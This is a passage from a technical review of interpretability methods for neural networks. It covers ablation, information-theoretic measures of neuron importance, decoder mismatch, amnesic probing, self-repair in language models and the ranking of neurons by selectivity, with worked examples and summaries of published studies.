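Synergy within the sub-network determines neither of these. Suppose the label is the XOR of neurons A and B, and a third neuron, C, is a copy of the label. A and B have a full bit of synergy about the label, but ablating them removes no information about it because C remains. To predict the effect of an ablation, a measure has to account for the neurons outside the selected group. The O-information of a group's own members, with or without the label, leaves those neurons out.

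### Information loss and decoder mismatch

The later layers of a trained network act as a decoder that turns activations into an answer. Their weights were trained on intact activations and stay fixed during an ablation experiment, so they may decode an ablated layer badly even when it still contains the answer. This damage is called decoder mismatch.

Gutknecht and colleagues separate it from information loss exactly, using log-loss as the measure of performance. Log-loss is the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. It is 0 for a network that is always right and fully confident, and 1 bit for one that gives even odds on every yes-or-no question. The split is

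added log-loss = vⱼ × I(X; Y) + (mismatch after ablation − mismatch before)

Mismatch is the network's log-loss minus the lowest log-loss any decoder could achieve from the same activations. Three imaginary networks that answer a balanced yes-or-no question show how differently the terms can combine. All figures are in bits.

| Ablated neuron | Information lost | Mismatch before | Mismatch after | Added log-loss |
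|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only carrier of the label, used perfectly | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Only carrier of the label, outgoing weights of zero | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One of two copies of the label | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The second row is the first counterexample from Venkatesh and colleagues. Ablation destroys the only information about the label, but the network gave even odds before ablation and still does afterwards. A fall in mismatch exactly offsets the loss of information.

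In the third row, both neurons have an activation of +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and the next layer outputs "yes" with 99% confidence if their sum exceeds 1 and "no" with 99% confidence otherwise. Zero ablation of one neuron leaves a sum of +1 or −1, so the network always outputs "no" and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The label can still be read from the other neuron, and a decoder with its threshold at 0 would classify every input correctly.

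Vulnerability therefore sets a lower bound on the log-loss after ablation, but no upper bound. It also sets a lower bound on the damage only if the intact network was already making nearly the best possible use of the layer. According to Gutknecht and colleagues, the change in mismatch in a trained network is typically positive and may be the larger of the two terms. A large drop in accuracy after ablating a synergistic sub-network is thus compatible with no loss of information. Retraining only the later layers, with the neurons still ablated, could test this. Any accuracy that comes back was lost to mismatch, though an unsuccessful retraining would not prove that the information had gone. The choice of replacement value can also reduce mismatch, but by the ablation identity it cannot change the information lost.

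### Where the floor applies

The proof assumes that later layers receive information about the input only through the layer under study, which is true in a simple layered network. Transformers, and image classifiers such as ResNet-50, also have connections that carry activations around each layer and add them in afterwards. Information lost in an ablated layer may still reach the output by that route, so an attention head's vulnerability, calculated among the heads of its own layer, does not give a minimum for the whole model's error.

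The proof also covers only one layer at a time. If a sub-network spans several layers, ablating its earlier neurons changes the activations of later neurons outside it, so those activations no longer match the ones the researcher recorded.

Measuring the information is also difficult because an ordinary network computes with finely graded numbers and no randomness, so its activations can in principle identify each input exactly. The information they carry about the label then reveals little about how the network organises it. Binning the recorded activations afterwards doesn't solve this, because the later layers still receive the original values. Gutknecht and colleagues instead limited each neuron to eight activation levels during both training and use, rounding each activation at random to one of the two nearest levels. The main trends were the same with six or ten levels.

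They then calculated all the information terms on the training images, treating these as the complete population. The values are therefore exact, but they describe how the network encodes images it has already seen, where memorised answers can count as much as computed ones. Supporting a claim about generalisation requires the same quantities for test data, where they have to be estimated from a sample. That is hard even for a layer of five neurons with eight levels each, which can form 32,768 patterns.

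For large layers, an exact calculation on a fixed set of images can also become uninformative. With hundreds of neurons, nearly every image produces its own pattern of activations, usually even when one neuron is removed. The remaining neurons then identify the image and therefore its label, so every vulnerability is close to zero regardless of what the neurons do. Gutknecht and colleagues found vulnerabilities of practically zero in every layer of a larger network that compressed photographs of faces into 128 numbers and then reconstructed them. Its layers had up to 2,048 units, and the target was the photograph itself. The result could reflect real redundancy, but a calculation of this kind would probably give values near zero even without it.

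### Vulnerability against actual damage

Because mismatch has no upper limit, it was unclear whether vulnerability would predict the damage in real networks. Gutknecht and colleagues tested this on ten networks trained on MNIST. Each network had five hidden layers, three of which had only five neurons each. The networks reached 99.9% accuracy on training images and 95.5% on test images. The researchers set each of the 150 neurons in the narrow layers to zero, one at a time, and recorded the drop in test accuracy.

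They compared the drops with vulnerability and with five standard scores of a neuron's importance. Two scores measure the size of the neuron's incoming or outgoing weights, and two measure how much its activation varies and its average size. The fifth, Taylor saliency, uses the slope of the network's error to estimate how much the error would change without the neuron. The figures below are rank correlations, which equal 1 if a score ranks the neurons in exactly the same order as the drops do, and 0 if there is no relationship.

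| Score | First narrow layer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| Outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Variation in activation | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average size of activation | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| Taylor saliency | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Vulnerability was the only score that had a statistically significant correlation with ablation damage in every layer, and its correlation across all 150 neurons was 0.72. Outgoing weights predicted damage almost as well in the second layer but poorly in the first. This is good evidence that an observational measure can predict ablation damage, at least in very narrow layers. The result is more striking because vulnerability was measured on training images and damage on test images, so the theorem did not guarantee any relationship between them.

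The result may not extend to the measures researchers have used to select synergistic sub-networks. The comparison didn't include the O-information, or even each neuron's individual information about the label. Gutknecht and colleagues point out that pairwise synergy, which earlier work had linked to ablation damage, can be high even when the rest of the layer preserves the same information. The comparison also related the scores only to the loss of test accuracy. If ablation reduced training accuracy just as much, the vulnerable neurons would be necessary for the task but not specific to generalisation.

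In a second experiment, the researchers changed vulnerability through training. They used a form of dropout, a method that disables random neurons while a network learns, and set one of the five neurons in a chosen layer to zero for every image. This cut the layer's average vulnerability about a hundredfold and barely changed the intact network's accuracy. Ablating a neuron in a layer trained this way lowered test accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 points in the ordinary networks, depending on the layer.

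So a network can generalise about equally well whether or not the information in a layer depends on particular neurons. A highly vulnerable neuron may be essential to the network that contains it but not to solving the task. It is less clear from the experiment why ablation became harmless. Dropout spread the information more widely, but it also trained the later layers to cope with a neuron set to zero, which is how the neurons were ablated. Both information loss and decoder mismatch should therefore have fallen, and the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

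### Information that is present but not used

Interpretability researchers met a similar problem earlier with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If a probe succeeds, the information is present. But as Barez and colleagues explain, the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property, such as how common the word is, and the later layers may never use the property.

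Both of the counterexamples from Venkatesh and colleagues have counterparts in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that how strongly decodable information influences the output can also vary between models. Probes could recover a concept's broader category in all four language models tested. Changing activations along the directions found this way had a relatively strong influence on the predicted words in two Llama models, but the influence was often weak in Qwen3 14B.

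In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a direct test of whether a model uses a property. They train a probe to detect the property, remove the direction it relies on from the activations, and repeat until no simple probe can find the property. Then they measure how well the model still performs its task. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

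They applied the test to the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model. In the version below, the model could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property | Accuracy of probe | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest value | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% | 32% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
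| Type of name, if any | 94% | 86% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries from the last layer quite well, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the property's importance (0.085), although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

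"Not used" here means not used from that layer onwards. When the word was hidden and the model had to predict it from context, removing phrase boundaries from some of the middle layers did reduce accuracy. The model may have used the information in earlier layers, and the information may have remained in the last layer without being used again. Similarly, a sub-network selected for its information about the label could contain information that the model no longer uses.

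Amnesic probing, like ablation, can damage more than its target. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for three of the properties. The original method removed hundreds of directions. For a finer classification of parts of speech, with 45 types, this reduced word accuracy from 94% to 15%, but removing as many random directions reduced it to 5%, so the result could not show that the model used the property. A more precise method removed only 45 directions. Accuracy then fell to 65%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94%. The model therefore did use the information, but removing it lowered accuracy by 29 points rather than 79, and most of the original drop came from damage beyond the target.

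## How can ablation mislead?

Ablation can make a part of a network look more important than it is, as the original version of amnesic probing did. Such errors come mostly from the replacement value. Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is, mostly because other components can do the same job.

### A neuron that carries no information

Suppose a network receives a number x, which is −1 or +1 equally often, and has to output its sign. One neuron outputs x, and another outputs 5 whatever the input. The next unit adds the two activations, subtracts 5 and outputs "positive" if the result is above zero, so the network is always right.

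Zero ablation of the constant neuron leaves x − 5, which is −6 or −4, so the unit always outputs "negative" and accuracy drops to 50%. Mean ablation and resampling both replace 5 with 5, so accuracy stays at 100%. The neuron's entropy is zero, so it carries no information about x or anything else. All the damage from zero ablation comes from decoder mismatch, because the unit still subtracts 5 after the neuron's output is set to 0.

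The network needs this neuron in the sense that the next unit works only if it receives a 5, but a programmer could build the 5 into that unit and delete the neuron. Information measures respond only to variation in a neuron's output, as mean ablation does, so they would never select this neuron. If researchers checked such a measure against zero ablation, neurons like this one would make it look worse than it is.

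*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a similar case in a tiny transformer that reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. A compiler had built the transformer from a written program, so the correct circuit was known. One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input, so the connection is essential under zero ablation but irrelevant under resample ablation. Earlier researchers had graded three automatic circuit-finding methods against the circuit that zero ablation requires, although all three methods used or approximated resampling. None scored perfectly, but all three did when graded against the circuit that resampling requires.

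### Activations the network never meets

Mean ablation can also mislead. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) mentions a pair of neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, a combination that no input produces. This could matter for grokking, since a network that adds with trigonometric identities may well store numbers as positions on circles. Resampling uses only values that have occurred, but it can combine them in new ways, so one neuron may indicate the digit 3 while its neighbours indicate a 7.

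Li and Janson distinguish two effects of ablating a component. Deletion removes the information the component carried. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or in a way no real input would cause. Every complete ablation of a component deletes the same information, so any difference in damage between two of them must come from spoofing.

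To minimise spoofing, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average. They find this constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it in small steps, as in training. No other complete ablation can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average damage from a mixture cannot be lower than the damage from its best constant.

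Three small networks show how the four methods can differ. The first is the network with the constant neuron. In the other two, the labels "yes" and "no" are equally common, and a neuron's activation is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The third, from the discussion of decoder mismatch, answers "yes" only if the sum of two copies exceeds 1. The figures are accuracy after ablation.

| Ablated neuron | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
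|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only carrier of the label | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One of two copies, where "yes" requires both | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

In the last row, the optimal constant is +1. The sum is then 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so the network reads the label from the surviving copy. Even optimal ablation does not always eliminate spoofing. If the network in the second row always answers with 99% confidence, any constant makes it wrong half the time. Its log-loss rises to 3.3 bits, although the ablation deleted only 1 bit of information.

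Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to" and should continue with "John". They ablated each attention head and each block of neurons separately and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage measured with the standard methods comes from the replacement value.

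They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names and so changes little apart from the names. Its ranking of the components correlated at 0.91 with that of optimal ablation, 0.83 with those of resampling and mean ablation, and 0.59 with that of zero ablation.

Optimal ablation could make a sub-network look more self-sufficient than it is. In a sufficiency test, the experimenter fits a constant for every component outside the sub-network. These constants can't carry information about the particular input, but they can carry information about the task, for example by making the model more likely to output a name. In a study of generalisation, the experimenter should fit the constants on examples outside the test set.

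### How far the verdict can move

The IOI circuit is a set of attention heads and connections that Wang and colleagues identified by hand in GPT-2 small in 2023. They scored it by the margin, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name in the sentence. When they ablated the complement, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin.

Miller and colleagues recalculated this figure in several reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues had defined the circuit by its edges (the connections between components) but tested it by ablating nodes (the components themselves). Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores. In the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the whole model did. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference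 was statistically clear only when nodes were ablated. Ablating the complement at every position in the sentence, rather than only at the positions the circuit left out, also lowered the scores.

The result also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model's margins on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. On a few real sentences, the circuit's margin was hundreds of times the model's.

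These results come from one small, old model, and later work on newer models suggests that the choice of replacement value matters less. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments on necessity and specificity with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. Those conclusions rest on comparing ablations of the same kind, and such comparisons are probably more stable than any single score. The method for selecting the circuit mattered more. Two selection methods produced circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined components, while the circuits that one of those methods produced for two different tasks shared 56%.

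### When either of two parts is enough

Ablation can also miss a cause. Suppose two neurons, A and B, both copy the label, with an activation of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The next unit outputs "yes" if their sum is at least 1, so either neuron is enough (a logical OR). Zero ablation of either neuron alone leaves accuracy at 100%. Ablating both makes the output always "no", and accuracy falls to 50%. Testing one neuron at a time would suggest that neither matters, although together they carry all the network's information about the label.

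The information is arranged the same way as in the last row of the table above, where zero ablation of one copy caused a 50-point drop. In that row the next unit needs both copies, but here it needs only one.

Philosophers call a case like the OR network overdetermination. Mueller illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so if we consider what would have happened without one of the throws, we conclude that neither was a cause.

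Ablating neurons one at a time can understate their joint effect even when they aren't exact copies of each other. Suppose each of two neurons adds 4 to the input of a unit with an S-shaped (logistic) response, which levels off just below 1. The unit outputs 0.9997 with both neurons active, 0.982 with one ablated, and 0.5 with both ablated. Ablating both lowers the output by about 14 times the sum of the two separate effects.

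It is unclear how often this happens in large language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in one. Mueller also wrote that when several components contribute to the same result, their effects usually add up, so each one's contribution can be measured. However, researchers often keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, so they may miss components with weak effects.

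Testing groups of neurons would solve the problem, but even testing only groups of three in a layer of 250 neurons would take about 2.6 million tests. Mueller recommends a check that takes less computation: activating a component on inputs where it is normally off, as well as ablating it where it is on. In the OR example, setting either A or B to 1 on a "no" input changes the answer to "yes", so this check finds both. Resampling sometimes activates a component by accident. In this example, it sets A to 1 on half of the "no" inputs, and accuracy falls to 75%.

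### Self-repair

In a variant of the story, one rock reaches the bottle first and the other flies through the space where the bottle had been. Stopping either rock alone doesn't change the outcome, because the other still hits the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption. Similarly, when one component of a language model is ablated, other components can change their output and make up for part of the loss.

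McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this by comparing two measures of importance. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A component's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of a given token. Ablating the component removes this contribution and may also disrupt later components, so one would expect the logit to fall by at least the direct effect.

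One study tested a model with 7 billion parameters on factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. To ablate a layer, the researchers replaced its output with the output it produced on each of 15 other prompts. In most layers, ablation changed the logit of the model's preferred answer by less than the layer's direct contribution to that logit. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual to the answer. Some later blocks of neurons, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, lowered it less. The model's developers had trained it without dropout, so they had not randomly disabled parts of it during training.

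Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to single attention heads and ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

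Part of self-repair comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Ablating a head tends to shrink the total, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions count for more. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, including 0.5 from the ablated head, and the rescaling raises what is left by 2%. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Its strength depends on the ablation method. For one head they chose as a clear example, ablation shrank the total on 91% of tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

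### Looking for backups after the damage

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses self-repair to find backups. Its main test case is the IOI circuit, in which three heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. Ablating all three lowers the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. After this ablation, the combined direct effect of eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

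The method starts from a set of components already known to matter, the primary set, and has four steps.

1. Record the model's outputs when it is intact and when the primary set is ablated.
2. Ablate each remaining head by itself in the intact model, and measure how much the outputs change.
3. Ablate each head again with the primary set already ablated, and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the first change from the second, and rank the heads by the result.

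If neuron A in the OR example is the primary set, B's effect grows from 0 to 50 percentage points, while an irrelevant neuron's effect stays at 0. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single units in the intact model is not always enough to distinguish a backup unit from an irrelevant one. They construct one of each with the same activation, the same slope (the rate at which the output responds to a small change in the unit) and an ablation effect of zero.

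The proof does not cover measures that compare units with one another, such as measures of redundancy, and this limit also matters in practice. Gong and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing scores 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.94, and the best standard measure from the intact model scored 0.67. But a measure based on which heads are active together reached 0.93 without any ablation. It was worse at picking out a set of heads that worked like the backups. When the researchers ablated its top eight heads along with the name movers, the effect was no closer to that of ablating the real backups than when they used eight random heads instead.

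Two controls support the main result. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by ablating them. When they used the 16 best matches as primary sets, the score fell to 0.40, so the result depended on losing the name movers in particular, not on damage in general. They also ablated the name movers while holding the method's top eight heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads could not compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads instead.

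Outside this circuit, the evidence is positive but weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with higher scores tended to do more of the measured repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a primary set to ablate first, so it can't be used if ablating single neurons has found neither A nor B.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether the other components respond to damage at all. They propose that the compensating components always oppose the ablated one to a fixed degree, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing.

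They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers call these neurons the core. They express any replacement value for a core neuron as a dose:

dose = (v − m) ÷ (a − m)

where v is the replacement value, a is the neuron's normal activation on the statement, and m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements of the pair. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4.

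| Value given to the neuron | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal activation | +1 | +1 |
| The midpoint, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Its activation on the other statement | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |

Here zero ablation does not remove the neuron's signal. The zeroed neuron supports the wrong answer on the true statement twice as strongly as the false statement would make it, and its support for the right answer on the false statement doubles. Mean ablation has a similar problem when the two activations are close together. If the activation is 5.1 on the true statement and 4.9 on the false one, and the neuron's average over the data is 4, the dose on the true statement is −10.

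Ahmad and colleagues then set the core to a series of doses and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right answer. The units were neurons and similar directions in the weights, which the researchers had selected because they promoted or suppressed words related to truth or falsity. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

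A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight. If its baseline is 0.5 and its slope is −1.5, it contributes −1.0 in the intact model and +0.5 at a dose of 0. The intermediate doses suggest that its contribution changes steadily with dose, but someone who saw only these two points might conclude that the unit had reversed its effect in response to the damage.

Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at the untested doses of +0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model. The size of the slope was also partly predictable without running the model, as it correlated with a measure of how well each unit's incoming weights matched the core's output (correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.82). In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could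 affect followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

### How much self-repair is real?

Both accounts agree that when an important component is ablated, others contribute more, which keeps the behaviour going. In the IOI circuit, ablating the name movers removes 0.28 of the margin. Holding the eight known backups at their normal outputs as well removes another 0.57. The name movers therefore contribute about three times as much as the simple ablation suggests.

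Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the primary set fails, whereas in the dose account they are coupled to it all along. The dose account seems to fit the IOI circuit better. The backups already had a direct effect of 0.57 in the intact model, and Gong and colleagues found that their contribution grew step by step as more name movers were ablated, as expected if the slope is fixed. However, the evidence that the relationship is linear comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well. Some components in other circuits may be dormant.

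Estimates of the role of rescaling also differ. Ahmad and colleagues attribute to rescaling at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed in the IOI circuit, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance. The three studies used different interventions and measures, so their figures don't directly contradict one another. Replacing an activation with its value on a similar sentence should shrink the running total less than setting the activation to zero.

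If the dose account is right, the amount of self-repair in an experiment depends partly on a dose that the experimenter did not choose. For example, a zero ablation with a dose of −2 would cause a larger response from a counterweight than a true removal would. Comparing the self-repair of two heads is therefore not very informative unless both received similar doses.

Some behaviours show no sign of a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied how four models choose between living and non-living continuations. A person is likely to come after "The bridge was inspected by the", and a thing after "The bridge was flooded by the". Ablating the 20 most important connections in each model left less than 6% of the difference between the two cases. Ablating any other set of 20 connections tested left at least 58%.

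They then searched what remained of each model for a second circuit, and the best one they found also recovered less than 6%. This was expected because the remaining network as a whole had already lost the behaviour. It is more informative that nothing compensated for the loss of the 20 connections. Punzo and colleagues caution that their search could have missed a backup spread across a very large number of connections. The results also don't rule out copies among the 20 connections, because all 20 were ablated together.

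### Synergistic and redundant neurons under ablation

These errors don't affect synergistic and redundant neurons equally. Suppose the label is the XOR of two neurons in one network, while in another, two neurons each copy the label and either is enough, as in the OR example. In both networks, the pair carries 1 bit about the label, the next layer decodes it perfectly, and the network depends entirely on the pair.

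| Zero ablation | Accuracy with the XOR pair | Accuracy with two copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One neuron | 50% | 100% |
| Both neurons | 50% | 50% |

Ablating one neuron at a time would suggest that the synergistic neurons are essential and the redundant ones useless. Ablating both neurons in a pair shows that each network depends equally on its pair. If ablating single synergistic neurons does more damage, the experiment may therefore be measuring how easily other neurons can replace them rather than how much the network uses them.

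Ablating whole groups removes this bias only if each group contains all the copies. A group of 40 redundant neurons may have duplicates elsewhere in the layer, so ablating all 40 could still do little harm. In a highly redundant layer, ablating most of the random groups that researchers use as matched controls would also leave copies of the ablated neurons intact. Ablating a synergistic group could therefore do far more damage than ablating its controls, even if the network uses all of these neurons to generalise. One would expect ablating redundant neurons to have a small effect whether or not the network uses them. To find out whether it does, an experimenter has to ablate the copies together, or activate one of them on an input where it is normally off and see whether the answer changes.

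## Do the neurons with the most information matter most in trained classifiers?

Before anyone ablated neurons in order of synergy, researchers tested whether ablating a neuron that reveals a lot about an image's class by itself does a lot of damage to an image classifier. The first experiments found that it did not, but later work showed that this was partly because they had compared neurons from different layers.

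### Scores for single neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, mainly used a score called class selectivity, which they adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (m − r) ÷ (m + r)

where m is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and r is its average activation on all the other classes. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

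Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, used three scores from information theory. Two are the neuron's entropy and its mutual information with the label. The third, Kullback-Leibler (KL) selectivity, measures how far the neuron's behaviour on one class departs from its usual behaviour:

KL selectivity = the largest value, over all classes y, of Σ p(t | y) log₂ [p(t | y) ÷ p(t)]

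Here t is the neuron's state (on or off), p(t) is how often the neuron is in that state overall, and p(t | y) is how often it is in that state on images of class y. The sum runs over the two states.

The scores can rank the same neurons differently. Suppose the ten digits are equally common and each neuron's activation is 1 when on and 0 when off.

| Neuron is on for | Class selectivity | Entropy | Mutual information | KL selectivity |
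|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 and nothing else | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| Every digit from 0 to 4 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A random half of the images of each digit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both selectivity scores are highest for the neuron that detects 3s, but mutual information is highest for the neuron that splits the digits in half. Entropy is the same for that neuron as for one that responds at random.

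### Networks that generalise rely less on single neurons

Morcos and colleagues first compared classifiers trained on correctly labelled images with classifiers trained on images whose labels had been partly or completely shuffled. A shuffled label has nothing to do with its image, so a network can get it right only by memorising it. They then set more and more neurons to zero, in random order, and tracked accuracy on the training images. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy significantly faster than networks trained on the true ones.

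Their explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity. If one network relies on 90 of its 100 neurons and another on 40 of its 100, ablating a random neuron has a 90% chance of removing one the network relies on in the first case and a 40% chance in the second.

The pattern also appeared in networks trained without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In another 192 networks trained with varied settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

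These experiments measure generalisation, but they compare networks and do not identify the neurons responsible for it. The learning rate (the size of the training steps) differed among the 200 networks and could have affected both generalisation and robustness. Robustness to ablation also does not guarantee generalisation. When Morcos and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels with dropout, the networks could lose about the same fraction of neurons as dropout had disabled, with little effect on accuracy. Beyond that fraction, their accuracy fell much faster than that of networks trained on true labels.

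Large drops in accuracy under random ablation are more typical of networks that memorise than of networks that generalise, so a large drop after ablation does not by itself show that the experimenter has found a generalising sub-network. A network that generalises well could still contain a small group of essential neurons, since ablating a few neurons at random would usually miss most of that group.

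### Selective neurons and damage

Morcos and colleagues then ablated neurons one at a time in networks trained on true labels and measured the increase in loss on the test images. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, they ablated all the positions of a neuron together. The rank correlation between class selectivity and the increase in loss was 0.095 on handwritten digits and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, where the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Mutual information with the label was also generally a poor predictor, although there seemed to be some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 networks.

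Overall accuracy can hide large effects on particular classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), cited by Amjad and colleagues, describes ablating the ten neurons in one layer that were most informative about a given class. The network's probability of detecting that class fell by more than 40% on average. If a classifier has 200 equally common classes, losing 40 percentage points on one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. Ablation can also improve accuracy on other classes, which offsets part of the loss.

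*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some neurons mattered for most classes, some only for specific classes, and some not at all. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reported class-specific effects in an audio model. Ablating 22 neurons that responded to both angry and happy speech reduced accuracy on those two emotions, while accuracy on the others changed only slightly. Ablating random neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the classes.

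Such results show that a neuron's information about a class can indicate which answers depend on that neuron. They don't show that the neuron matters specifically for generalisation.

### Ranking neurons from different layers together

Amjad and colleagues suspected that the weak correlations came from mixing neurons from different layers. They trained simple layered networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and averaged results over 35 or 50 networks for each combination of settings. They calculated the scores on validation images that were in neither the training set nor the test set. This avoids a weakness of the digit study by Clauw and colleagues, which used test labels to select the neurons.

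They ablated neurons cumulatively, because a network with many duplicate neurons may hardly change when it loses only one. In one set of experiments, they ranked all the neurons in an MNIST network together and ablated those with the lowest scores first. If the scores identify important neurons, this should do less damage than ablating neurons at random, but it did more when neurons were ranked by entropy or mutual information. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and large in networks trained with dropout. Ablating neurons with low KL selectivity did slightly less damage than random ablation, but not in some other experiments, such as those on Fashion-MNIST.

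The reason was the neurons' depth in the network. Neurons in the first layer detect general features, such as a stroke that appears in several digits, so each carries little information about the class. Neurons in the second layer combine these features and are individually more informative, but they get all their information from the first layer. In the dropout networks, most first-layer neurons had less mutual information with the label than any second-layer neuron. Each layer had 100 neurons, so ablating the 100 lowest-ranked neurons removed nearly the whole first layer and left the second with almost no input.

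Four imaginary neurons show how this can reverse a correlation.

| Neuron | Layer | Information about the class (bits) | Accuracy lost when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 0.1 | 30 points |
| B | First | 0.2 | 40 points |
| C | Second | 0.6 | 5 points |
| D | Second | 0.7 | 10 points |

Within each layer, losing the more informative neuron does more harm. But across all four neurons, the rank correlation between information and harm is −0.6, because the second layer's neurons are more informative and losing one of them does less harm. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

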